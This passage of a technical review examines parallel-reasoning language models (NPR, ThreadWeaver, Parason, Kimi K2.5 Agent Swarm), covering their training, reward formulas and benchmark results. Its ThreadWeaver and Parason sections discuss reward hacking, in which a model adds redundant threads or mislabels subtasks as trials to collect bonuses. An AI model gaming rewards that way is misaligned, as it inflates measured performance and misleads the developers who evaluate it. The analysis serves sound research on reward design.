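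The largest gain came from a weaker starting model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, so that it answers without long reasoning first. Its average rose from 39.9% to 58.9% after imitation and to 64.4% after reinforcement learning. The abstract reports this gain of 24.5 percentage points as a 24.5% improvement. The researchers trained no sequential version of this model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from forking and how much from learning to reason at length. I don't expect forking to explain most of it, because it added so little to the stronger model.

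If a problem counts as solved when any of eight attempts is correct, NPR solved two more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems than the original Instruct model, and two fewer of the AIME 2024 problems.

### Tokens per second

In the conference abstract, Wu and colleagues report "inference speedups up to 4.6×", measured by tokens generated per second. The largest speedup was on AIME 2025, where NPR generated 2,980 tokens per second, compared with 647 for the sequential model. The speedup was 4.1× on AIME 2024 and HMMT, 3.5× on ZebraLogic and 2.9× on AMC 2023.

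As with Multiverse, a higher token rate doesn't necessarily mean a faster answer. NPR would solve an AIME 2025 problem 2.3 times as fast if it wrote twice as many tokens, counting every plan, thread and takeaway, but no faster if it wrote 4.6 times as many. The paper gives neither the total tokens per answer nor the time to finish one, so the actual saving, if any, is unknown. The triangle example, which used five threads for two subtractions, suggests that NPR writes a good deal of extra text.

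### What a 100% trigger rate means

NPR's parallel reasoning rate was 100% on all eight benchmarks. Wu and colleagues define this rate as the share of solutions "exhibiting parallel reasoning", but they don't give a minimum number of threads.

That matters because the format appears to permit a block with only one plan. The model's documentation page, BIGAI's *Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR)*, includes a prompt that says a guideline holds "one or more" plans and expressly allows a single plan where one is enough. *Parason* counts any answer with a parallel block, and its grammar also accepts blocks with one entry. If NPR's rate works the same way, 100% means only that the model always follows the format, which would be expected after two stages that discarded every answer in any other form.

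The speed measurements show that most of the model's forking runs several threads at once. The model generates three or four times as many tokens per second as a sequential model on comparable hardware, which it could not do one thread at a time. But these speeds are averages, so they can't establish that every answer contains a block with several threads.

This is adaptive in one sense, because the model chooses the number of threads and their tasks. But Xie and Lian would let the model decide when to split a problem, whereas NPR is trained to split every one, unless it uses one-plan blocks to reason sequentially. Wu and colleagues say that harder problems lead to broader exploration. The speed figures fit this loosely, since the ratio is lowest on AMC 2023, where NPR gets 93.1% right. But HMMT has a lower ratio than AIME 2025, even though it is much harder for the model. The paper doesn't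 report the number of threads per block at each level of difficulty, which would show whether harder problems lead to more threads.

There is a reasonable case for forking every time, because a required format can't fade away during training as Parallel-R1's forks did, and NPR needed no bonus that might draw training away from correct answers. Redundant threads can also limit the damage from a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the model must find where the function (2 − x) / log(2 − log(x − 2)) is defined, with logarithms to base 10. The answer is every x between 2 and 102 except 12, where the denominator is zero. One of three threads wrongly concludes that x must be below 10, so 12 needs no separate exclusion. The model recalculates the upper limit in its takeaway and gives the correct answer.

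The same example, which the paper presents as a split into subproblems, weakens the claim that NPR divides problems up. The first plan already covers the whole question, and the third largely repeats it. The recovery also depended on new calculation in the takeaway, which BIGAI's prompt forbids.

The paper treats sequential answers as a failure by calling them a "fallback", although it also says that earlier models use sequential generation "to reach better performance". Sequential answers do suit some problems, such as simple sums. NPR could not learn this from plain text, because its training never rewarded an unforked answer outside the format, however good it was. Allowing such answers in the last stage, with the same reward for correctness, would show how much the model still forks when forking is optional.

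## ThreadWeaver: rewarding a shorter critical path

NPR generates tokens faster than a sequential model, but its developers don't report whether users get their answers sooner. Lian and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, designed ThreadWeaver to shorten the wait for an answer without losing accuracy. They released it in late 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They started from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model that already reasons at length before it answers. After sequential reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B gets 78.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for NPR, and writes about 19,400 tokens per problem.

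Lian and colleagues argue that most questions are easy enough to answer sequentially in large batches, but that a few hard ones are valuable enough to justify using several GPUs.

### Ordinary requests to an ordinary engine

A small program, the orchestrator, manages the threads by sending text to a standard inference engine and reading what comes back. One of the paper's examples asks for the remainder when dividing 5¹²³⁴ by 9,797, which is 97 × 101. The run goes as follows:

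1. The program sends the problem. The model starts reasoning, opens a parallel block and writes a numbered outline for each thread: find the remainder for 97, and find the remainder for 101. The tag that closes the outlines makes the engine stop.
2. The program sends one request per outline. Each contains all the text so far, including both outlines, followed by a thread marker with its own number. Thread 1 finds 95, thread 2 finds 88, and each stops at its closing tag.
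3. Once both threads have finished, the program joins their texts in order and closes the block.
4. The program sends the joined text as a new request. The model combines the two remainders into the answer, 2,714, and continues until it writes more outlines or finishes.

The engine processes only ordinary text, so it doesn't need Multiverse's cache stitching. A run can contain many forks, but a thread can't fork again. The researchers found that one level of forking often gave a good speedup and was simpler to build. All threads share a limit of 40,000 tokens.

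An operator can also switch the program off. The model then writes the outlines and threads one after another, like any other text. This suits a busy server where total throughput matters more than how long one answer takes.

### A prefix tree for training

During training, the model should learn to write each piece of text from exactly what it will have in front of it when it runs. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens up to the end of the outlines, threads of 30 and 50 tokens, and a conclusion of 20. It corresponds to four requests:

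| Request | Text before the new part | New text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Problem | Reasoning and outlines | 100 |
| Thread 1 | First 100 tokens | Thread 1 | 130 |
| Thread 2 | First 100 tokens | Thread 2 | 150 |
| Conclusion | First 100 tokens, thread 1, thread 2 | Conclusion | 200 |

Training on these separately would mean processing 580 tokens, many of them repeated. ThreadWeaver instead puts them into a prefix tree, which stores any shared beginning once and branches where the texts differ. Here, the tree has a trunk of 100 tokens and two branches. One branch contains thread 1 (30 tokens), thread 2 (50) and the conclusion (20), and the other contains only thread 2 (50), for a total of 250 tokens.

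Thread 2 appears twice because the model first writes it without access to thread 1, then rereads it as text that follows thread 1.

The training program then flattens the tree into one sequence. An attention mask lets each token attend only to tokens on its path back to the root, and position numbers count along that path. The model learns only from the new text in each request. The researchers also include the whole trace as one ordinary example, so the model can still work without the orchestrator.

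Unlike Multiverse's mask, this one serves only to pack the training examples efficiently.

### From 959 rewritten traces to 17,491 of its own

The training problems came from Polaris-53k, a collection of 53,291 math problems. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each, and 36,296 were correct and complete. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these solutions and had GPT-5 turn them into parallel traces.

GPT-5 first received a solution with numbered lines and returned the line ranges of steps that could run in parallel. A program then cut up the original text, so GPT-5 never had to copy it. Next, GPT-5 looked for phrases in each thread that referred to a neighbouring thread and suggested the smallest possible replacements. This check has a gap, because GPT-5 saw only the first and last five lines of the neighbouring thread and could miss a reference to something in between. Finally, it wrote the outlines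 using only the text before the fork. After removing faulty traces, the researchers had 959. (*Parason* later built its training data from 964 traces that the team released.)

GPT-5 decided where to fork with the complete solution in front of it, but a model normally has to decide while it is still solving the problem. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 959 traces, had it attempt all the Polaris problems in parallel mode, and kept 17,491 correct and well-formed answers for a second round of fine-tuning.

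| | Original solutions | GPT-5's rewrites | The model's own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 1,000 | 959 | 17,491 |
| Total tokens | 10,377 | 11,143 | 11,176 |
| Critical path | 10,377 | 8,278 | 9,153 |
| Forks per trace | 0 | 6.26 | 4.00 |
| Threads per fork | | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Tokens per thread | | 541 | 969 |
| Acceleration ratio | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.22 |

On its own, the model forked less often than GPT-5 did with hindsight, and its threads were longer.

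The next table shows how each stage affected results on AIME 2024.

| Training | Well-formed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.0% |
| GPT-5's rewrites | 56.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5's rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 41.9% | 77.9% |
| Own traces | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| Own traces, then reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own traces improved the format of its answers but not their accuracy, which rose only with reinforcement learning. More than a quarter of the final model's answers still contain a malformed block, often because the model ran out of tokens or stopped before closing the block. NPR discards such answers during training, but ThreadWeaver's reward does not depend on format.

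As with NPR, training worked best on text close to the model's own. Qwen3-8B scored only 62.2% after fine-tuning on Multiverse's traces, which came from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. However, a model can learn less from even suitable parallel traces than from sequential ones. Among versions of Qwen3 that had only been pretrained, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.4% with parallel traces and 37.4% with sequential ones, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% and 55.1%. The gap is 5 points for the smaller model and 9.6 for the larger, though the paper describes it as roughly 5% for both.

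### A speed bonus for correct answers

A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns

1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − critical path / total tokens.

For a sequential answer, η is 0 and so is the bonus. The bonus reaches its cap when η is 0.4, which corresponds to an acceleration ratio of 1.67.

Xie and Lian explain that this design avoids rewarding the number of threads, which a model could increase by starting many short, useless ones. They also see no point in pushing a model to fork when it can't solve the problem.

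However, η measures the critical path only as a share of the total. Consider three correct answers to the same problem:

| Answer | Critical path | Total tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| Forked | 10,000 | 12,500 | 1.10 |
| Forked, with a redundant thread of 2,500 tokens | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.17 |

The sequential answer finishes first and gets the lowest reward. The redundant thread saves no time, but it raises the reward because it runs in parallel with a longer thread.

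### One advantage for all threads

A forked run consists of several requests, but the reward depends on the run as a whole. Lian and colleagues give every token in it the same advantage, whichever thread it belongs to. They show that this follows from the usual learning rule. If the model writes text cₘ in response to context xₘ in request m, the probability of the run is the product of the probabilities P(cₘ | xₘ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

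log P(run) = log P(c₁ | x₁) + log P(c₂ | x₂) + ...

The learning rule multiplies the run's advantage by the gradient of log P(run). Because log P(run) is the sum of the requests' log probabilities, each request's gradient is multiplied by the same advantage, even if some requests ran at the same time.

This proves that a shared advantage pushes the model in the right direction on average, but not that it is the most efficient choice. The paper doesn't test separate credit for each thread, which worked better in *Recursive Agent Optimization*.

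### Why the bonus can overwhelm the answer

ThreadWeaver leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows why, using groups of four attempts (the real groups had eight).

| Group | Rewards | Advantages, ordinary GRPO | Advantages, ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.12, 1.10, 1.10, 1.08 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 |
| Two correct | 1.10, 1.10, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.55, +0.55, −0.55, −0.55 |

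When every attempt is correct, only the bonus varies. Its standard deviation is only about 0.014, so dividing by it turns a difference of 0.02 into an advantage of 1.41. This pushes the model harder than being right instead of wrong does in the second group. Making the bonus ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Without the division, the push for correctness is more than 27 times as strong as the push for speed.

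The effect was large on AIME 2024:

| | Accuracy | Total tokens | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

The first version had a better acceleration ratio, about 1.61 compared with 1.25, but it used 43% more tokens, had an 11% longer critical path and solved fewer problems.

*GDPO* (2026) handles combined rewards differently, by normalizing each one separately before adding them up. When every answer in a group is correct, this would still magnify the speed bonus unless the designer reduced the bonus's weight after normalizing.

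Lian and colleagues also discuss reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. ThreadWeaver could do this by adding redundant threads to collect a larger bonus. They saw no clear evidence of this. They credit the 40,000-token limit, the small, capped bonus, and the demonstrations, which taught the model to divide problems sensibly.

The version with the standard deviation is nearly a counterexample. Its bonus, estimated from average token counts, was about 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the final model, yet its answers were slower and less accurate. It started from the same kinds of demonstrations, so they were evidently not enough to prevent the problem. Keeping the bonus small relative to the reward for correctness probably matters most.

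Penalizing the length of the critical path itself would remove the incentive to add redundant threads. The researchers decided against this because token counts are hard to put on the same scale as correctness, and a badly scaled penalty would discourage long reasoning on problems that need it.

### Accuracy and waiting time

The sequential baseline is Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of steps, 350. In the table, the speedup is the baseline's critical path divided by ThreadWeaver's, calculated for each problem and then averaged. For a sequential model, the length of the critical path equals the total number of tokens.

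| | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Tokens, sequential | Critical path, ThreadWeaver | Total tokens, ThreadWeaver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 | 16,900 | 21,100 | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 | 27,300 | 1.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13,800 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 1.16 |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7,200 | 6,400 | 7,700 | 1.23 |
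| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 | 8,400 | 1.53 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15,200 | 12,800 | 15,500 | 1.21 |
| Average | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 | 15,800 | 1.22 |

ThreadWeaver nearly matches the baseline's accuracy but exceeds it only on AIME 2024. The average speedup of 1.22 weights short and long problems equally. Dividing the mean critical-path token counts gives 15,100 / 13,200 = 1.14, which is a better guide to the time saved over a whole set of problems. ThreadWeaver uses only about 5% more tokens in total.

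On AIME 2025, the model forks a fair amount, with an acceleration ratio of 1.18, but it writes 11% more than the baseline, which cancels most of the gain. Lian and colleagues found that the model rechecks its work more on these problems and suspect that the training data didn't cover them well.

More than half of the record speedup on Minerva Math comes from writing fewer tokens, although the researchers attribute the speedup to independent calculations and checks. ThreadWeaver writes 21% fewer tokens in total than the baseline, so it would finish about 1.26 times as fast even if its threads ran one after another. The extra fine-tuning may be responsible for the shorter output, since the researchers also applied length limits when they selected the model's own traces, and the baseline had no such stage. A sequential model fine-tuned on its own shorter solutions would be a fairer comparison.

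It is also unclear how much the speed bonus contributes, because the researchers didn't train a version without it. The acceleration ratio was already 1.22 in the model's own traces before reinforcement learning, and was between 1.14 and 1.25 on the benchmarks afterward. The bonus may have done more to preserve forking than to increase it. On AIME 2024, 85.2% of ThreadWeaver's answers contain a fork, whereas Parallel-R1 mostly stopped forking when it was rewarded only for accuracy.

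To measure running time, the researchers ran ThreadWeaver eight times on each of 50 MATH500 problems. It took an average of 162 seconds when its threads ran in sequence on one GPU and 142 seconds when they ran in parallel on four, a speedup of 1.14 times. Both setups used the same forking model, so the speedup measures the benefit of running its threads in parallel, not the gain over the sequential baseline.

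### What the model puts in its threads

The paper gives one example of a useful division of work and one of a wasteful one, but doesn't report how often each occurs. In the wasteful example, the model has to find how many zeros 42! ends in, which only requires counting the factors of 5 (8 + 1 = 9). The first fork assigns this sum to one thread and a test of the method on smaller factorials to the other. According to the researchers, both threads end up doing both jobs. The model then forks again to recount the factors of 5 and confirm that there are enough factors of 2.

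In the better example, the model must evaluate sin(A + B) × sin(B − A), where sin A = 0.4 and sin B = 0.5. One thread starts to expand the product, but the expansion is cumbersome, so it switches to a more convenient identity. The other calculates the value numerically and gets about 0.09. After the join, the model forks again. One thread uses the identity to get exactly (0.68 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.09, while the other repeats the numerical calculation.

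ThreadWeaver presents this as forking into distinct strategies. Unlike the late forks in Parallel-R1's examples, this fork is a real check, because an algebra mistake would probably have produced a different number. But both threads work on the whole problem, so the fork makes the answer more reliable without dividing the work. The second numerical calculation also adds little to the first.

Xie and Lian say that models discover such patterns on their own, including running the next step alongside a check of the previous one. ThreadWeaver's model more likely learned this from the demonstrations. GPT-5 was told that a check on an intermediate step can often run in parallel with the steps that follow, so ThreadWeaver's model had probably seen this kind of fork many times before reinforcement learning began.

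## Parason: separate subtasks and competing attempts

In ThreadWeaver's remainder example, each thread found a number needed for the answer. In its trigonometry example, each thread worked on the whole problem by a different method. ThreadWeaver uses the same tags and reward for both kinds of fork. *Parason*, which Zhengyang Zhang and colleagues released in August 2026, gives them different names, tags and rewards. The model, Parason-8B, has 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested it only on mathematics.

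### Subtasks and trials

A subtask is a piece of work whose result the answer needs. A trial is one of several rival attempts, and a single success may be enough. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their format with the Game of 24. With the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, two threads could run as trials. One could set the 6 aside and try to make 4 from the other three numbers, since 4 × 6 = 24. The other could set a 9 aside and try to make 15 from 6, 9 and 10, since 15 + 9 = 24. The first cannot succeed, but the second works because 9 × 10 / 6 = 15.

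The model could then fork again to check its solution, 9 × 10 / 6 + 9. One thread would check that the arithmetic gives 24, and the other that the expression uses each number exactly once. These checks are subtasks because the solution is valid only if it passes both.

Whether a thread is a competing attempt or a separate subtask sometimes depends on how the search turns out. If four numbers can't make 24, a model can prove this only by finishing every attempt, so each attempt becomes a case in the proof.

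Parason waits for all the trials to finish and puts all their texts into the parent's context, just as it does with subtasks. A parent needs every subtask's result, but it could discard failed trials, or stop the others as soon as one succeeds, as Liu and colleagues' message-passing model does. Parason instead leaves any choice between trials to the reasoning that follows the join. Subtasks and trials differ in their tags and in how the model is rewarded for them during training.

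Earlier work also included trials. Yang and colleagues separated collective branches from selective ones, and Wu and colleagues' model used three rival methods to find one angle of a triangle. Parason adds the requirement that the model declare which type of fork it is making, so a reward can favour one or the other.

### How often models try rival approaches

*Parason* argues that earlier systems neglected the more common type. To support this, the researchers examined existing models' reasoning on 100 problems from each of several datasets. For open models, they split the text at blank lines and had a language model group the pieces into logical steps. They then used a second prompt to label each step. A trial step introduces an idea "whose success is uncertain but worth exploring", and a subtask step belongs to a known solution path and contributes directly to the answer.

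On Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up 65.5% of the steps for DeepSeek-V4, an open model, and 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The share was higher on hard problems than on easy ones.

These figures show that models do a lot of tentative reasoning on hard problems, but they don't measure how much of it could run in parallel. The second prompt offers only two labels, trial and subtask, and neither prompt asks the labeller whether a step could have started without the steps before it. The first prompt tells the labeller that pieces beginning with "Alternatively", "Wait" or "But" probably start a new subproblem. "Alternatively" often introduces an independent attempt, but "Wait" often introduces a correction to the previous line, which can't be written until that line exists. A second approach may also depend on what the model learned when the first one failed.

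This probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Yang and colleagues, who put only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's branches in the selective category. They used a different set of problems and counted branches that their labeller had judged independent.

The comparison between the two models is even weaker. OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, already divided into steps, so the researchers labelled those steps instead of the full reasoning. A summary may compress a page of routine calculation into one step but give every change of approach a separate step, which would inflate the share of trials. The percentages also count steps rather than tokens, so they don't measure computation, although the abstract describes them that way.

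### Tags, tools and training data

Parason's format follows a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which arrangements of tags are valid. A parallel block opens with outlines that state the purpose of the fork. Subtask or trial tags then mark each branch's type, and a thread tag holds the branch's result. During generation, a program called XGrammar blocks any token that would break the rules, a control that ThreadWeaver lacked.

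The serving software treats each branch as a tool call, like a request to run a calculator. Otherwise, a fork runs much as it does in ThreadWeaver, with no changes to the model's attention.

The training examples came from 964 traces that the ThreadWeaver team released. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each fork as a subtask fork or a trial fork. Where Gemini found trials, Qwen3-8B wrote additional ones and Gemini wrote a goal for each. The original solutions had reached their answers without these extra trials, so the model learned to make wider trial forks than the problems required.

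For simplicity, no training example nests one type inside the other. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model sometimes nested them anyway, for instance by starting trials within a subtask.

### A reward with four adjustments

After imitation, the researchers trained the model with a version of GRPO on the Polaris problems that ThreadWeaver also used. With shorter symbols than theirs, the reward for a rollout is

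R = −1 + 2C × (1 − αT + β_subtask S + β_trial V + min(ρη, ρ_clip)).

- **C** is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore always earns −1, however it used its threads.
- **T** is the length of the critical path, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean. The coefficient α sets the penalty for a long wait.
- **S** is the share of all tokens that the model wrote inside subtask threads, also in standard deviations from its mean. The coefficient β_subtask sets the bonus.
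- **V** is the same measure for trial threads, with its own coefficient, β_trial.
- **min(ρη, ρ_clip)** is ThreadWeaver's capped speed bonus, where η is one minus the critical path divided by total tokens.

Suppose α and β_trial are both 0.1, β_subtask is 0, and the speed bonus has ThreadWeaver's settings (ρ = 0.5, with a cap of 0.2). A correct rollout with an average critical path, an average share of trial text and η = 0.4 gets a reward of −1 + 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.4. If its share of trial text is one standard deviation higher, the reward rises to 1.6. If its critical path is also one standard deviation longer, the reward falls back to 1.4, so at these settings extra trials can offset the penalty for a longer critical path.

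Measuring T in standard deviations solves the problem of scale that led ThreadWeaver's designers to avoid such a penalty. But it also means that a small difference in length can change the penalty as much as a large one, if all the attempts at a problem are about equally long.

Like ThreadWeaver's speed bonus, the trial bonus can reward a redundant thread. If 6,000 of a run's 12,000 tokens are in trials, adding a useless 3,000-token trial raises the trials' share from 50% to 60%.

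The model also chooses the tags. XGrammar checks that they form a valid block, but the reward does not check whether a thread tagged as a trial is a competing attempt. A model could therefore earn the trial bonus by tagging ordinary subtasks as trials.

### More threads, and a longer wait

The researchers tried three sizes of each bonus, first with no penalty on the critical path (α = 0) and then with α = 0.1. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Total tokens are estimated by multiplying the critical path by the acceleration ratio.

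| Training | Trigger rate | Critical path | Acceleration ratio | Total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 14,100 | 1.27 | 18,000 | 78.3% |
| Trial bonus 0.025 | 77.3% | 15,200 | 1.46 | 22,000 | 79.9% |
| Trial bonus 0.05 | 84.0% | 15,800 | 1.61 | 25,000 | 80.4% |
| Trial bonus 0.1 | 98.8% | 15,700 | 1.71 | 27,000 | 80.4% |
| Subtask bonus 0.025 | 70.1% | 14,900 | 1.48 | 22,000 | 79.5% |
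| Subtask bonus 0.05 | 79.3% | 16,600 | 1.75 | 29,000 | 80.3% |
| Subtask bonus 0.1 | 89.6% | 15,400 | 1.73 | 27,000 | 80.1% |
| Trial bonus 0.025, α = 0.1 | 62.3% | 13,200 | 1.46 | 19,000 | 79.4% |
| Trial bonus 0.05, α = 0.1 | 79.7% | 13,600 | 1.50 | 20,000 | 79.3% |
| Trial bonus 0.1, α = 0.1 | 95.3% | 14,500 | 1.72 | 25,000 | 80.3% |
| Subtask bonus 0.025, α = 0.1 | 53.7% | 13,400 | 1.34 | 18,000 | 79.0% |
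| Subtask bonus 0.05, α = 0.1 | 81.3% | 13,200 | 1.60 | 21,000 | 78.0% |
| Subtask bonus 0.1, α = 0.1 | 96.5% | 14,300 | 1.74 | 25,000 | 78.0% |

With the largest trial bonus and no penalty, the trigger rate rose from 69.3% to 98.8%, the acceleration ratio from 1.27 to 1.71, and accuracy from 78.3% to 80.4%. However, the critical path also grew from 14,100 to 15,700 tokens, so users would wait 11% longer for an answer. The acceleration ratio rose because the model wrote more text off the critical path, roughly 11,000 tokens instead of 4,000. As a result, each answer took about 50% more computation.

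*Parason* nevertheless concludes that it "reduces token latency by about 1.7×", but that figure is only the acceleration ratio. Token latency increased in all six runs without the penalty, compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

The higher trigger rate is a clearer result. Parallel-R1 mostly stopped forking under an accuracy reward, and Parason's bonuses prevented that. But the smallest subtask bonus barely changed the rate from its level after imitation, and adding the penalty lowered it to 53.7%.

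The bonuses' contribution to accuracy is less clear. The sweeps don't include a run with both bonuses set to zero, so the comparison with imitation alone doesn't separate the effect of a bonus from that of ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. All six runs without the penalty gained between 1.2 and 2.1 points, whichever type of fork they favoured. Raising the trial bonus from 0.025 to 0.1 added only half a point.

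### Do subtask bonuses shorten the wait?

According to Zhang and colleagues, the bonus for trials improves accuracy by widening the search, and the bonus for subtasks reduces latency by shortening the longest path. The next table gives averages for the three sizes of each bonus over four benchmarks, now including AMC.

| Training | Critical path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13,200 | 82.2% |
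| Subtask bonus, no penalty | 14,500 | 84.0% |
| Trial bonus, no penalty | 14,400 | 84.4% |
| Subtask bonus, α = 0.1 | 12,500 | 82.9% |
| Trial bonus, α = 0.1 | 12,700 | 83.9% |

The claim about latency doesn't hold here. Without the penalty on the critical path, the subtask bonus lengthened that path about as much as the trial bonus did. Adding the penalty reduced latency by shortening the path about equally with either bonus, but it also lowered accuracy by about half a point with trials and one point with subtasks.

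The differences between the bonuses are also small compared with the variation between runs. Without the penalty, for instance, the critical path rises from 13,800 to 15,600 tokens and then falls to 14,100 as the subtask bonus increases. Trials do have a slight advantage in accuracy, both with and without the penalty, but it would take repeated training runs to tell whether the bonus causes it.

The results may be similar because both bonuses taught the model to put more text in threads, and the type of thread mattered little. One could test this by counting the subtasks and trials in each trained model's answers and checking whether the tags were accurate. But the published sweep results show only whether an answer forks and how much text runs in parallel.

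The best evidence for the subtask bonus comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers capped the critical path and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 | 16,384 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.8% | 41.8% | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Subtask bonus 0.025 | 16.7% | 45.2% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| Subtask bonus 0.05 | 26.8% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
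| Subtask bonus 0.1 | 34.7% | 60.3% | 74.4% | 75.7% |

The gains are large, especially under the tighter caps. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the largest bonus improved accuracy by 18.5 points. Evidently, a model can take longer on average when it has no cap but still make more progress within a fixed time. Perhaps its threads help it reach an answer early and it then keeps checking, though the experiment doesn't show this.

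The test covers only the subtask bonus, so it can't establish that subtasks save more time than trials. It also caps the critical path but not the total tokens, so a model that forks more can write more under the same cap. The comparison is fair if only waiting time matters, but a vote over several capped answers would be a useful baseline for someone paying for the computation.

The run with a small trial bonus and the penalty offers the best compromise. Across four benchmarks, its critical path was 12,100 tokens, 8% shorter than after imitation alone, and its accuracy was 1.6 points higher. On the three benchmarks in the first table, the model forked in 62.3% of its answers, less often than before reinforcement learning.

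### ThreadWeaver and Multiverse in the same table

*Parason* also gives figures for two earlier systems on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. ThreadWeaver has a trigger rate of 83.7%, a critical path of 13,300 tokens, an acceleration ratio of 1.18 and an accuracy of 77.6%. For Multiverse-32B, the corresponding figures are 65.6%, 10,300 tokens, 1.16 and 63.8%.

Only some of these figures are new measurements. Multiverse's accuracy and ratio match the averages of Yang and colleagues' published results, but its trigger rate and critical path are new, since the original paper reported neither. ThreadWeaver's accuracy also comes from its published scores, but the MATH500 and AMC results are swapped. Correcting this lowers the three-benchmark average from 77.6% to 77.3%.

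ThreadWeaver's critical path matters more for the comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that all their runs with the penalty have shorter critical paths than ThreadWeaver's four-benchmark average of 14,800 tokens. That average agrees with Lian and colleagues' figures. But for the three benchmarks in the other table, *Parason* gives ThreadWeaver an average of 13,300 tokens, while Lian and colleagues' figures imply about 15,800. Compared with 13,300, every Parason run without the penalty has a longer critical path, and only two of the six runs with the penalty have a shorter one, by about 100 tokens.

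Parason's clearest lead over ThreadWeaver is on AIME 2025, where its accuracy reaches 70.6%, compared with 60.5%. The model already scored 67.9% after imitation alone, before reinforcement learning, so the new reward can't explain most of this lead. The demonstrations can't easily explain it either, because they came from almost the same traces that ThreadWeaver started with. The two teams may have tested their models differently, for example with different length limits, which would matter most on AIME 2025, where the answers are longest.

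### Seconds on the clock

The researchers measured running times on AIME 2024, using A800 GPUs and a model from step 200 of training. They grouped the 30 problems by difficulty.

| | Problems | Total tokens | Critical path | Threads in parallel | Threads in sequence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 21,300 | 12,500 | 188 s | 304 s | 1.62 |
| Medium | 11 | 36,800 | 21,200 | 336 s | 465 s | 1.38 |
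| Hard | 6 | 50,300 | 29,000 | 487 s | 716 s | 1.47 |

*Parason* labels the slower times only as "sequential". They are 12.6 to 14.3 milliseconds per token of the forked answers, so they appear to be times for writing the same answers one thread after another. If so, the speedup, like the one in ThreadWeaver's timing test, is not a gain over a model that doesn't fork.

Over all 30 problems, the average time fell from 445 seconds to 302, a speedup of 1.47. This was lower than the acceleration ratio of 1.73, partly because tokens on the critical path took longer when threads ran together. Each took 15 to 17 milliseconds.

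The Parason paper concludes that harder questions offer more work to run in parallel. They do offer more tokens, because their answers are longer. But the acceleration ratio stayed between 1.70 and 1.74, so the proportion of parallel work hardly changed with difficulty.

*Parason* reports no results for a sequential model trained on the same problems. The closest substitute is Lian and colleagues' sequential Qwen3-8B, which solved 78.3% of AIME 2024 with an average of 19,400 tokens. In Parason's timing test, the critical path averaged 19,000 tokens, only 2% less, while the model wrote 32,800 tokens in total. At the average speed of Parason's one-thread-at-a-time runs, 19,400 tokens would take about 263 seconds, less than the 302 seconds Parason needed when running its threads in parallel. This estimate is rough because the two teams' test conditions may differ, but it leaves little reason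 to think this version of Parason answers AIME problems faster than a good sequential model.

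## Kimi's Agent Swarm: a production model trained to create subagents

ThreadWeaver and Parason are research models with 8 billion parameters that solve math problems in text. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that can hand parts of a task to copies of itself, each with its own search, browsing and coding tools. Moonshot offers this mode, called Agent Swarm, to paying subscribers. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning, and is the most detailed public account of learned forking in a commercial product.

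### Forking with tool calls

The orchestrator is the instance of the model that divides up the task, and the subagents are the instances that carry out the parts. The orchestrator forks with two tools. `create_subagent` creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt that sets its role, and `assign_task` sends it a piece of work. The orchestrator can assign several tasks at once, and each subagent returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can also search, browse and run code itself.

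Parallel-R1 and AsyncThink first had to be trained on thousands of examples to learn their fork tags. K2.5 could already call tools, and it forks by making a tool call. Moonshot describes no separate set of demonstrations for forking.

In one of Moonshot's examples, the user supplies 24 hours of gameplay video from *Black Myth: Wukong*, split into 32 files, and asks for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator creates 32 subagents, one per file. Each extracts frames from its video, analyses them and saves the results to disk. The orchestrator then reads the 32 analyses, starts nine more subagents to cut short clips, and builds the page.

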